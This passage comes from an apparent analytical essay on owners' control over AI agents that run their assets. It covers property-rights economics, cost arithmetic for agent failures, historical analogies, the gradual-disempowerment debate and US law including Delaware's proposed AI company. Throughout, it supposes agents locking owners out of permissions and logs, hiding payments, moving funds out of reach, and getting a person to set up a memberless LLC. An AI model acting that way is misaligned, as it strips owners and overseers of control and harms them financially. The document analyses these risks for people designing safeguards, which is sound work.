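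Barzel argues in *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* that economic rights are incomplete because measuring all of an asset's attributes accurately would cost too much, so others can always capture some of them. A server's attributes include processor time, storage, the data on it and the reputation of its network address with other machines. If the company checks only whether its website is working, an agent with administrator credentials could run other programs on the servers at night without anyone noticing. The company would lose that processor time even if the agent gained nothing from it.

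Kirsten Foss and Nicolai Foss use Barzel's distinction to criticize the idea of residual control. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* points out that the property rights theory assumes that rights over physical assets are perfectly enforced and that contracts over people's investments in their own skills can't be enforced at all. In practice, both are enforced imperfectly. Employees who phone friends abroad at work or take the company car on holiday capture attributes of assets that their employer owns.

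Their main example shows that this can change who ought to own an asset. A mechanic learns to repair three unusual cars more cheaply than anyone else can. Property rights theory implies that he should own all three, because otherwise the drivers could demand a share of what his skill is worth. But if he owns the cars and rents them out, the drivers have less reason to be careful. Checking every part for wear would cost him too much, so he adds the same mark-up to every driver's rent to cover the damage. A driver who finds it easy to drive carefully may therefore do better to own her car than to rent it from him, because the rent would make her pay for other drivers' carelessness.

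A driver who owns her car looks after it because she bears the cost of any damage. An AI agent that doesn't care about money would not have that reason, so the result about drivers doesn't apply to it. But part of the critique still applies to the company, which can safely count as its own only those uses of its servers that it can observe and, if necessary, stop.

A company's internal rules have the same weakness as its legal title, because a computer system may not enforce either. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) distinguishes a person's documented right to decide from whether the system will enforce it. Shariff also proposes a score for the gap between documented and practised authority, but has not yet tested it. For example, a company's policy may allow its head of security to revoke any credential, but if the agent has removed that person's permissions, the server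 will refuse the command.

Some scholars object to calling mere ability a right. Cole and Grossman (2002), in *The Meaning of Property Rights*, argue that economists define property rights inconsistently and sometimes in ways that depart from legal usage. Under a definition based on ability, a thief who can drive a stolen car has some economic right to it. The objection matters here because a legal right lets its holder call on others for help. A company locked out of its servers can ask a court, the police or the data centre's staff to let it back in, and the agent has no similar claim on them. Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Economic Property Rights*, accept that a person's economic rights depend partly on legal ones. Legal title thus helps a company regain the use of an asset, and its value to the company depends on how long that takes and what happens in the meantime.

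### What a failure can cost the owner

A simple sum can put these effects together. It is an original illustration with invented figures and does not come from the economists discussed above. The owner's exposure is

daily loss × days until the owner notices and acts + cost of running without the agent + value already moved out of reach

The daily loss is net of any useful work the agent still does, and it excludes the value moved out of reach, which is counted separately. Suppose the agent is costing the company $50,000 a day, and the company takes 4 days to notice and cut it off, losing $200,000. Running the business without the agent until a replacement is ready costs another $1 million in lost sales and temporary staff. The agent has also moved $300,000 to accounts the company cannot reach. The total exposure is $1.5 million.

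The 4 days include time to decide and intervene as well as time to notice. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, any of which can fail. Indicators may lag behind events, managers may be unable to decide, and an intervention may come at the wrong time or in the wrong place. A company might take two days to see that something is wrong, one to agree on what to do and one to find and revoke every credential. Agreeing takes longer if several departments must all consent. Incident reports can show how long noticing takes in practice.

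Operating, guarding and substituting each mainly enlarge a different term.

| Route | Term it mainly enlarges | Example of a change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent operates the servers, and staff forget how | Cost of running without the agent | From $1 million to $2 million | $2.5 million |
| The agent guards the servers and controls the logs and permissions | Days until the owner notices and acts | From 4 days to 30 | $2.8 million |
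| The agent finds substitutes, such as outside accounts and machines | Value already moved out of reach | From $300,000 to $900,000 | $2.1 million |

The routes also affect each other. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that staff who no longer run the servers are slower to recognize a problem, so letting the agent operate them also delays the owner's response and gives the agent more time to move things. If the $300,000 left at a steady $75,000 a day, acting after 2 days instead of 4 would save $100,000 in daily losses and keep another $150,000 from leaving. The total would still be $1.25 million, because faster detection would not reduce the $1 million. In this example, a company that spent its whole safety budget on monitoring would not reduce the largest part of the loss. Substitution can also prolong the daily losses after the owner acts, if the agent uses copied customer data on a machine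 elsewhere.

Guarding is the most dangerous route because an agent that can prevent withdrawal can continue even after someone notices the problem, so the number of days has no natural maximum. At $50,000 a day, with the other terms unchanged, the total passes $10 million after 174 days. Any limit has to come from something the agent doesn't control, such as a power cable that an employee can unplug. Limited liability would only shift the excess to the company's creditors and customers.

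Administrator credentials on a server are normally not enough for this. They may let the agent lock out every user, but someone with access to the building can still switch the machine off. That takes roughly as long as it takes to notice the problem, decide to act and get there. The time becomes unlimited only if the agent also controls access to the building, or if the people with access refuse to act.

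### When an owner will withdraw its assets

Even an owner that can withdraw its assets may choose not to. A threat to withdraw is credible if, when the owner has to choose, it would be better off withdrawing than not. In the example, the company must compare the $1 million cost of running without the agent with the losses that withdrawal would prevent. The $500,000 it has already lost by the fourth day does not affect the choice, because withdrawing would not recover it.

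If no more money is leaving, those losses are $50,000 a day, and withdrawal pays only if the problem would otherwise last more than 20 days. If the agent's vendor promises a repair within 10 days and the company believes it, keeping the faulty agent would cost at most $500,000, half the cost of cutting it off, so a rational owner would keep it. If another $75,000 a day were still leaving, the break-even point would fall to 8 days, and the company should withdraw at once.

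Aghion and Tirole call this kind of restraint contingent delegation. The agent needs no approval to start a project, but the principal can review it later and stop it. Stopping it causes her some loss, so she does so only when letting it continue would cause a larger one. Their examples include impeaching a president and taking over a badly run company. This protects the owner against disasters but leaves the agent free to cause smaller losses, and the harder the agent is to replace, the larger the losses the owner will tolerate. An agent that operates everything can therefore leave the owner with more to lose by withdrawing its resources than by letting it continue, even if it does nothing to block the withdrawal.

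An owner may also have good reason to delay a withdrawal it has already decided on. Suppose 10 days of preparation would cut the cost of running without the agent from $1 million to $400,000, but the owner would lose $500,000 over those 10 days. Waiting would save a net $100,000, which makes sense if the agent is merely incompetent. If the agent might use the time to copy data or lock people out, the owner has to weigh that saving against a possible loss with no clear limit, and would probably do better to act immediately.

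An AI agent may not respond to a customer's threat to stop using it, but its vendor wants to be paid and will take the threat more seriously if the customer could manage without the model. Aghion and Tirole note that a patient superior who expects to deal with many subordinates can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. By the same logic, a large customer might accept a $1 million loss once to convince other vendors that it carries out its threats. A small company with a single supplier would gain little from doing so.

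The owner can make its threat of withdrawal more credible by making withdrawal cheaper, for example by keeping staff who can run the servers, testing its backups and having a second model ready. These measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. An automatic cut-off, such as credentials that expire every day unless an employee renews them, seems less expensive and would stop the agent even if nobody noticed a problem. But an owner that faces a bill of $1 million whenever the credentials lapse will make sure that somebody renews them, and may eventually give that job to the agent.

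## Historical cases of owners who no longer ran or guarded their assets

Owners had other people run and guard their property for centuries before software could do either. This history is evidence about AI agents only by analogy. In *Why do we need social singularity*, a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI, Jedlička (2026) uses historical comparisons to point to patterns that recur when technology changes a society, without implying that AI will follow any precedent exactly.

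Writers on AI usually choose such cases because control changed hands, so the cases cannot show how often owners lose control. Estates whose stewards behaved well for generations get less attention.

The people in these cases also differed from AI agents. Owners could influence them by offering or withholding food, pay or revenue, which may have no effect on an agent. Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can start a thousand copies in an afternoon, while a sultan needed years to train a regiment. Soldiers became loyal to a master or to each other through years of service, but an agent's conduct comes mainly from its training and instructions.

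| Case | Who held title | Who operated | Who guarded | What changed | What the owner kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1250 | The Ayyubid dynasty | Officials and commanders | Slave soldiers | The soldiers killed the sultan | One prince's title, for four years |
| Oil concessions, 1950s to 1970s | Foreign companies, under contracts with host states | The companies | Host states, under threat of foreign force | Western powers intervened less | Often a smaller share of the profits, sometimes only compensation or nothing |
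| The Grosvenor family's London estate, 1677 to today | The family and its trustees | Builders and leaseholders | Courts and the state | From 1967, some leaseholders could buy the family out | Much of Mayfair and Belgravia |
| European landed estates during industrialization | Aristocratic families | Mostly tenant farmers | Courts and the state | Industry outgrew farming | In Britain, often the land, but much less relative wealth and power |

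### Guards who took the state

Mamluks were slave soldiers, many of them Turkic. Rulers in the Muslim world captured them in war or bought them from merchants, and some were sold as boys by their own families. As-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, relied heavily on them. He died in November 1249, while Louis IX of France was invading the country. His son Turanshah inherited the throne, but as-Salih had distrusted him and kept him far from Egyptian politics, so Turanshah hardly knew the soldiers who now guarded him.

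The Egyptians defeated the crusade and captured Louis. El-Merheb, in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, argues that Turanshah used the king's captivity to consolidate his rule, but that it also gave the Mamluks an opportunity to assassinate him. They killed him on 2 May 1250. For the next four years, an Ayyubid prince held the title of sultan as the puppet of Aybak, a Mamluk commander. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

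Turanshah had an undisputed right to the throne, but he had no one to enforce it against the guards who normally enforced it. He therefore could not withdraw anything from them and had no guaranteed leverage. Changing the guards did not remove the danger. In 1382 a Circassian mamluk took the throne from a dynasty that an earlier mamluk had founded.

The Mamluks most resemble an AI agent when the agent controls the permissions and logs that its owner would need to stop it. The comparison is weaker on motive, because the Mamluks wanted power and feared losing their positions under a new master, while a change of owner may not matter to an agent. But someone who inherits or buys a business run by an agent may, like Turanshah, receive title without knowing what the agent will do.

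### Oil companies and the obsolescing bargain

In the mid-twentieth century, a foreign oil company typically paid for and ran its wells, but the host government controlled the police and the army. The economist Raymond Vernon described what tends to follow in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out his model. Before the company invests, it can go to another country, so the government offers it good terms. Once the company has built its wells, it cannot move them, and the government can raise its taxes or seize the wells. Local firms also learn the business, which makes the company easier to replace. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain because the original terms no longer reflect what each side could get without the other.

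For a time, foreign force kept many of these bargains in place. Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, after Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh failed to renegotiate the Anglo-Persian Oil Company's terms (the company is now BP). Britain and the United States cut Iran's oil exports and in 1953 organized a coup against him. *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026) reports that few developing countries dared to renegotiate with multinational firms over the following decade. But around 1967, military interventions by the United States, Britain and France fell from about 2.4 a year to 1. Expropriations across all industries then rose from around 15 a year to 40.

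Paltseva and colleagues explain how a company can protect itself without an army. In their model, a government leaves the company alone only if

δV ≥ (1 − e)(r − T)

where V is what the government expects from the relationship from the next period on, δ discounts that future value, r − T is the revenue left to the company after this period's taxes, and e is the probability that the contract holds even if the government tries to break it. Suppose the company has $100 million left after tax. If the contract would hold 80% of the time, the relationship's discounted future must be worth at least $20 million to the government. If nobody enforces the contract, it must be worth $100 million. The company can meet the higher figure by investing slowly at first and promising more tax later, so that a government that seized the wells early would give up a lot.

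The data fit this account. Paltseva and colleagues studied 7,450 oil and gas fields that started production between 1960 and 1999, and measured how long each took to produce 66% of its 35-year output. After the late 1960s, American, British and French companies took about three years longer to reach that point in countries with weak institutions than at comparable fields in countries with strong ones. Companies from other rich countries showed no such change, which makes oil prices or new technology an unlikely explanation. Host governments' share of the profits rose by about 20 percentage points. When American troops arrived in parts of the Middle East after the Iranian Revolution, the delays and the governments' share both fell again. This is much better evidence than a single story of a lost asset, because it compares owners who lost their protection with similar owners who did not.

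Vernon's prediction did much worse outside natural resources. Eden and colleagues review studies in which manufacturers mostly kept their bargaining power, especially in high technology, because host countries still wanted the next product or process. The Mexican government's bargaining position against foreign carmakers was strongest when they entered and weakened as they built ties with local suppliers and distributors. Outcomes also differed among expropriated owners. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, an American company that had built alliances inside and outside the country, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing.

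An owner that gives an agent control of its accounts and machines is in a similar position to the oil company, but some of the company's defences do not carry over. A promise of future revenue may not influence an agent. Controlling the continuing supply of something the agent needs is more reliable. An owner that rents compute by the month commits little in advance and can stop the agent by not renewing. Money and data the agent already holds are more like the wells. Kennecott's defence also carries over in part, since banks, hosts and courts can help an owner recover assets if they have their own reasons to.

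### Passive owners who kept their claims

In 1677 Mary Davies married Sir Thomas Grosvenor and brought him farmland on the edge of London. Their descendants let plots on long leases to builders, who paid for the houses. Other people lived in them, and when a lease ended the house passed to the family. The Grosvenors built few of the houses and never needed an armed force of their own to collect the rent, but they still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia.

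Several things protected the Grosvenors. Nobody could move or hide the land. The courts that enforced the leases did not work for the leaseholders and could not expect to take the houses for themselves. Leaseholders also relied on those courts to protect their own rights against neighbours and lenders, so an attack on the whole system would have harmed them too. The Grosvenors could find another tenant without knowing how to build or run a house, so losing a tenant would still have left them with close to the full value of the property.

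Courts had protected the Grosvenor family against its tenants for generations, but they did not protect it against a change in the law. In 1967 Parliament gave many leaseholders of houses the right to buy out their landlords. The estate's trustees objected that the prices were too low, but the European Court of Human Rights upheld the law in 1986.

Dispersed shareholders depend on similar arrangements. Someone who owns a few hundred shares in a company cannot run it and knows little about it, but a register records the holding, directors owe legal duties to the company, and the shareholder can usually sell the shares. These protections make outright theft difficult, which preserves some minimum value for the shareholder, though that minimum is low if the company fails. They do not prevent managers from making bad decisions or paying themselves too much.

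These owners let others operate their assets but left the guarding to a separate third party. By contrast, nobody else controlled Turanshah's guards, and the oil companies relied for protection on the governments they were bargaining with. This is a reason to keep the power to revoke an AI agent's credentials with people or companies that the agent doesn't manage. It is weaker evidence about whether that separation would last if agents also did most of the work of banks, hosting companies and courts.

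### Millidge's argument from the aristocracy

European aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the land and control of politics, at a time when industry needed huge investments. Within one or two centuries they were at best minor players. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares humans to these aristocrats and AI systems to the industrialists. Millidge disputes some people's expectation that humans will live well off an AI-run economy because they will own its capital, much as aristocrats lived off their tenants, and gives five reasons why ownership might fail again.

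Millidge argues that what counted as capital changed. Wealth had mostly meant farmland, but factories and railways offered higher returns and could grow faster. He also argues that landowners could not keep up by investing in everything, because much of the growth went to new firms that outsiders could not easily identify or buy into.

Third, owners cannot capture all the value that others create with their assets. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus. He did not know what a site was worth to a factory owner, who therefore kept more of the gain. Fourth, these losses compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they will have half the economy after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, which Millidge thinks is closer to the truth, they will have about 3% after five. Finally,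 investors have little control over managers who know the business better, so owners may lose real authority long before their share has shrunk.

The compounding is arithmetically correct, but it shows only that the owners' share shrinks, not that their wealth does. Suppose the original owners hold everything in an economy worth 100, which doubles in each round while their share halves. After five rounds the economy is worth 3,200 and they still have 100, so they are no poorer, though their influence has collapsed. Millidge expects much the same for people, whose standard of living could rise while their relative power falls. Many British aristocratic families did remain rich, but those still prominent are a biased sample, and Russian nobles lost their estates altogether after 1917.

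The original owners' share also falls towards zero only if no wealth flows back to them. If newcomers gain 1% of the original owners' wealth in each round, but a tax returns 4% of the newcomers' wealth to those owners, the original owners' share settles at 80%. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could tax AI systems' wages, if they earn any, at more than 50%. If the original owners lost half of their wealth in each round, a tax would have to return half of the newcomers' wealth each time to keep the original owners' share at 50%.

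A more basic objection is that industrialists owned what they earned, and AI agents normally don't. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and that AI could invest this income for them in the new industries that aristocrats missed. This answers Millidge's second point well if the AI serves its owner faithfully. But an agent that kept some of the returns in accounts its owner couldn't reach would control wealth of its own, as the industrialists did, even without a legal right to own property. Agents could also gain such wealth legally if lawmakers adopted proposals to let AI systems hold assets.

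*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving nothing to save. This is possible but not certain, since companies also face competition and some still earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference. The aristocracy is therefore useful evidence that owners of old assets can miss out on new ones, but it offers little evidence about whether the new wealth would go to AI systems or to other people.

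### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Millidge's essay but argues more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, even if no AI system ever sought power.

According to this argument, these systems serve people fairly well, though imperfectly. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it, and both will have less reason to serve people who contribute little.

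Each loss then makes the others worse. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to influence laws. A state that taxes AI companies to support its citizens may make up for their lost wages, but the citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which rely largely on income from oil or similar sources and so need less from their citizens. People might end up relatively disempowered, living comfortably but with little influence, or absolutely disempowered, struggling to afford land, energy and food.

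For an individual owner, enforcement is the most important part of this argument. The Grosvenors could enforce their title because people staffed the courts and had reasons to uphold property rights. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes of the past needed human agents, who could refuse orders. Turanshah died because his guards could refuse, but that ability has also protected many people from their rulers. AI guards that always obeyed would make a coup by the guards less likely, but would also remove a check on whoever commanded them. No past state could do without people altogether, so history cannot show what would happen to property in one that could.

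*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people lead the dominant countries and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted, those systems would warn them that they were losing control, and so small a group could probably agree to stop. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power while AI systems do as intended is about ten times less likely than either a few people gaining extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do as intended. This argument is persuasive about the people at the top, but it gives little reason to think that the owner of a small company would keep control.

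Rulers can also keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has no say over taxes. But the monarchy lost its power through open conflict as well as slow change. Charles I lost a civil war and was beheaded in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The British case therefore supports fears of a violent takeover at least as much as fears of a quiet one.

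Jedlička makes the related objection that gradual scenarios include feedback that strengthens the danger but none that slows it down. People who saw their influence shrinking would probably organize against it, and fear of advanced AI could set off a major social conflict before the technology arrived. This is a reasonable criticism of any forecast of smooth decline. But strikes and mass refusal work because employers and states need people, so opposition would be most likely to succeed while they still do.

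Some states do support people whose work they don't need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, which considers an economy where AI and robots can do people's work, observe that almost every developed country makes large transfers to elderly and disabled people. They explain that such a system can support itself, since rich citizens pay their taxes partly because a legal system funded by other taxpayers would punish them for cheating. But today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to retire one day. Trammell and Ho also accept that a shock could upset the arrangement.

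Trammell and Ho's most extreme remedy would give citizens their own machines, each with a switch that let its owner redirect, shut down or destroy it. Citizens could then withhold their capital as striking workers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such switches could be very dangerous in critical infrastructure. The switches would also protect owners only as long as the owners, and not the agents running the machines, controlled the switches.

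## Legal texts: what an AI agent can hold, sign and own today

The Grosvenors' title protected them because courts enforced it. An AI agent cannot hold title to anything, because American law does not recognize AI systems as legal persons with rights and duties of their own (Alexander and Caviola, 2026). It therefore can't own the money in a bank account, be a tenant or sue a supplier. Whatever it buys belongs to a human or to a legal entity such as a company, and whatever it signs can bind only that person or entity.

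Software can take part in making contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid just because a program helped to form it, as long as the law attributes the program's action to the person the contract would bind. So an agent can commit its principal to a purchase that no human has looked at.

### What title lets a principal do

Andon Labs, for example, runs a San Francisco shop called Andon Market through an agent named Luna. Luna owns nothing, so Andon Labs can replace it with another agent without notice or compensation. Andon Labs can also cancel the corporate card and sell the shop's inventory. If it holds the business in a separate company, it can dissolve that company, but it must pay the company's creditors before keeping anything. If someone else has taken the shop's property, Andon Labs can ask a court to order its return.

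Andon Labs may also be able to disown a contract that Luna had no authority to make, but this right is weaker than the others because of apparent authority. Under that rule, an unauthorized contract still binds the principal if the principal's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe that the agent had authority.

Suppose Andon Labs pays for ten $500 orders that Luna places with a supplier, then tells Luna to spend no more than $200 at a time. If Luna orders another $500 of stock anyway, the supplier can probably hold Andon Labs to the order, because it hasn't heard of the new limit. Andon Labs can tell suppliers about the limit, but only the suppliers it knows about. If Luna instead signed for a $1 million loan from a lender that had never dealt with Andon Labs, the lender's claim would be much weaker, because nothing the company did suggested that Luna could borrow.

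Lawyers developed these rules for human agents. A court might instead treat Luna as a tool, like an automatic ordering system. Andon Labs might then find it even harder to disown an order, because there would be no separate agent whose authority it could deny. Either way, the law protects a principal's claim to its property better than it protects the principal from debts its agent incurs.

### An LLC with no members

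Somebody has to be there to use these rights. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, describes a way to remove that person. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, relies on the limited liability company (LLC), which can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Its owners are called members, and its internal rules are in an operating agreement. The route has four steps:

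1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which a program's output decides what the company does.
3. The agreement also provides that the company will not dissolve when it has no members.
4. The person leaves the company.

The second step resembles existing practice. Bayern points out that some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail, and that courts can enforce the result if the operating agreement adopts it. The fourth step, the founder's departure, makes the arrangement durable. Members can amend an operating agreement, so while the founder remains, the software governs only with the founder's permission. After the founder leaves, no member is left to change the rules, and the company keeps its property. The program is still not a legal person, but it directs a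 company with most of a person's commercial powers.

Whether the third step works depends on the state. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default, which an operating agreement may change or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. This wording seems less helpful to Bayern's argument, because it lets the founder choose a different period but doesn't plainly allow a company to go without members forever. If an agreement specified 500 years, a court would have to decide whether legislators meant to permit that.

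Bayern reports that lawyers tend to resist the argument because they expect courts to call the result absurd or to find that legislators never intended it. He replies that legislators have been giving software more legal scope, and cites a Vermont law that lets an LLC use blockchain technology, a shared ledger maintained by software, for all or part of its governance. But a Vermont LLC can do that and still have members, so the law is weak evidence that legislators would accept a company with no members.

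Bayern also doubts that anyone could bring a challenge. If a homeowner sells her house to an LLC that a robot operates, Bayern argues, she has been paid, and it would be odd to let her recover the house because she objects to the buyer's management. That argument is persuasive for a satisfied seller, but an unpaid creditor or the founder's heirs would have a better reason to sue, since a ruling that the company had dissolved could release its assets to them.

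His remaining, stronger argument is that any rule against memberless companies would be easy to get around. Everyone agrees that an LLC may have one member, and a cooperative member could leave the software alone and promise by contract never to change the operating agreement. Alternatively, the company could have thousands of members who can act only unanimously. Either arrangement would produce much the same company, but control would still differ, because a member who has promised not to interfere can break the promise and pay damages, while a founder who has left has no power to use.

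States that dislike such companies might not be able to keep them out. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal arrangements, so Bayern expects that a company formed in a permissive state could operate in others.

A principal who completed all four steps would give up the right to recover anything from the company, and few would do so by accident. The greater risk to other principals is that an agent could persuade or pay somebody to complete the steps for it, using money it had taken. The agent would need that person at least in Delaware, where Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC. GovTech reports that she attributed this to the "human touches" in the state's corporate governance policies.

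### Manfred's tax number

In May 2026 a software project called ClawBank claimed that its agent, Manfred, had acted without a human. *Manfred Has an EIN* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reports that the agent filled in Form SS-4 on the website of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, and received an Employer Identification Number, which identifies a business for tax purposes. It then opened an insured bank account in the name of an LLC and set up a wallet that can hold more than 30 cryptocurrencies and other digital assets. It was due to start trading by the end of the month. Justice Conder, ClawBank's developer, called the result a "zero-human company".

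A tax number does not make an agent a legal person or even create a company. An LLC is created when a state accepts its formation papers. BlockEden.xyz asserts that no human signed the LLC's founding documents, but doesn't identify which state accepted them or who the LLC's member is.

Two other roles matter more for control. Form SS-4 requires a responsible party, a natural person with a taxpayer number who ultimately controls the entity. Banks must also identify an account's beneficial owners, the people who own or control the company behind it. BlockEden.xyz names nobody in either role. It says ClawBank may have named Conder or another human on the tax form, who would then be the controller on record, or the form may have contained statements that the IRS would consider inaccurate. ClawBank says ownership and tax rules still apply "where required", which is consistent with a human owner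 but does not identify one.

BlockEden.xyz's account does not confirm who the responsible party and beneficial owner were, or whether a human approved any of the steps. The tax form, the state's formation record and the bank's customer file could show this, but BlockEden.xyz quotes none of them. The company also sells services for the blockchains that agents' wallets use, which gives it a reason to present the event as a breakthrough.

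The most ordinary explanation is that both files name a human. If so, Manfred did paperwork that a clerk could have done, and the person named can probably close the account. If the files give a false name, the company's position is weaker than its publicity suggests, because the bank could freeze the account as soon as it noticed.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware may soon let an AI agent manage a company openly. After the state legislature passed a resolution on the subject, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules. In July 2026, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the resulting proposal, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Nay is chief executive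 of Norm Ai, a start-up that sells AI compliance software and leads the project's industry side. The details are in a draft bill of 2 June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026).

An AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one member as its owner. The company could hold property, make contracts and sue in its own name, but the agent would own nothing. The member could dissolve the company at any time, read all of its records and change the agent's training or abilities. Only the member could start a lawsuit in the company's name. If the company lost its manager, the member would have to appoint another agent within 30 days and run the company in the meantime. A member that had forgotten how to run the business would struggle to do this.

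The draft blocks Bayern's route for AICs. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change that. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC. During the trial, the member must be a Delaware entity, such as a corporation or an ordinary LLC, and must name an individual as its contact. But the draft does not expressly require a human at the top of the ownership chain, so the committee that admits applicants would have to check for one.

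The agent must keep a signed log of every action it takes. This would help an owner notice trouble, but an agent that hid a payment from its owner could also leave it out of the log.

#### Capital and the liability shield

The member must give the AIC enough cash at the start and add more whenever the AIC falls short. The AIC's total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount that Delaware's Secretary of State will set, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or cash equivalents. It must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business.

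Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC has $400,000 in assets, mostly cash, and $250,000 in liabilities. It needs more than $350,000 in assets, so it meets the requirement. The agent then signs a contract that adds $200,000 in liabilities and brings in nothing of value. The AIC now needs more than $550,000 in assets, and the member owes it a little over $150,000. If the member doesn't pay, a creditor can enforce the obligation on the AIC's behalf.

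The owner of an ordinary LLC could normally refuse to put in more money and lose only what it had already invested. The AIC's member might not have that choice, so it could lose more. Another clause of the draft makes an AIC's debts the company's alone, and a court would have to decide how far the duty to add capital undoes that protection. The member could dissolve the company to prevent new debts, but the draft leaves unclear whether this would cancel a contribution the member already owed.

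The shield also has explicit exceptions. It does not protect the member from claims that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent if the company lacked adequate capital at the time. Even with adequate capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, which includes conduct the member should have known was illegal. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's registered purpose. This last exception, which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not mention, could apply to an owner who stopped paying attention.

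The registered purpose might help the owner of an AIC disown a contract, because the draft treats outsiders as knowing whatever is in the company's public filings. If an AIC registered to sell books signed a lease on a fishing boat, the boat's owner could not easily claim to have believed the agent had authority. A careless purchase that was relevant to the registered purpose, such as 6,000 unwanted bookmarks, would still bind the company.

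Other clauses make the company easier to sue. The draft presumes that an agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. It also presumes that the company knows whatever its agent knows or could derive from its training. A claimant would therefore have less need to prove what happened inside the model.

#### The sandbox

A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. It would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, along with lawyers and people with experience of AI. Applicants would have to explain how they would stop unauthorized activity in an emergency and swear that they were technically and operationally able to terminate the agent. The ability to terminate is the most useful requirement for control, because dissolving a company does not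 switch off the server its agent runs on.

If the Secretary of State had reasonable grounds to believe that a participant was breaking the rules or harming the state's interests, the Secretary could suspend it immediately and order its AIC dissolved. The participant could appeal only to the committee. Creditors could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacked capital or acted outside its purpose. These powers would help an owner whose own controls failed, but the owner could also lose a working business.

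John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do. The Delaware General Assembly draft is narrower. It excludes banking, limits each test to 24 months, and allows tests only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, a term the draft defines to exclude individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC supply a hotel with coffee but not sell a cup to a passer-by, so neither of Andon Labs' shops would qualify.

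#### Criticism and status

Much of the criticism is about the shield. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asked why anyone would protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He also reported that the law scholar Ann Lipton doubts the shield would work as intended. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objected that the official who would run the programme wrote the proposal with the founder of a firm that is building it. The state also has a financial interest. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has described a new type of entity as a "huge benefit" to that revenue.

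The sandbox would probably attract companies that courts can already reach, because an operator who wants to stay anonymous has little reason to join a programme that requires a named owner, capital and a log. This weakens Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's argument that autonomous companies will otherwise move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. The sandbox could still produce useful evidence about how well owners supervise agents, but the public might not see much of it. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that the bill would exempt many of the records from freedom-of-information requests.

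On 26 October James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). As of 19 November nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, Quinn reports. Its supporters expect to introduce it in 2027, and it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. If it passes, it will expire after 36 months unless legislators extend it.

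### Argentina's proposal and the American bans

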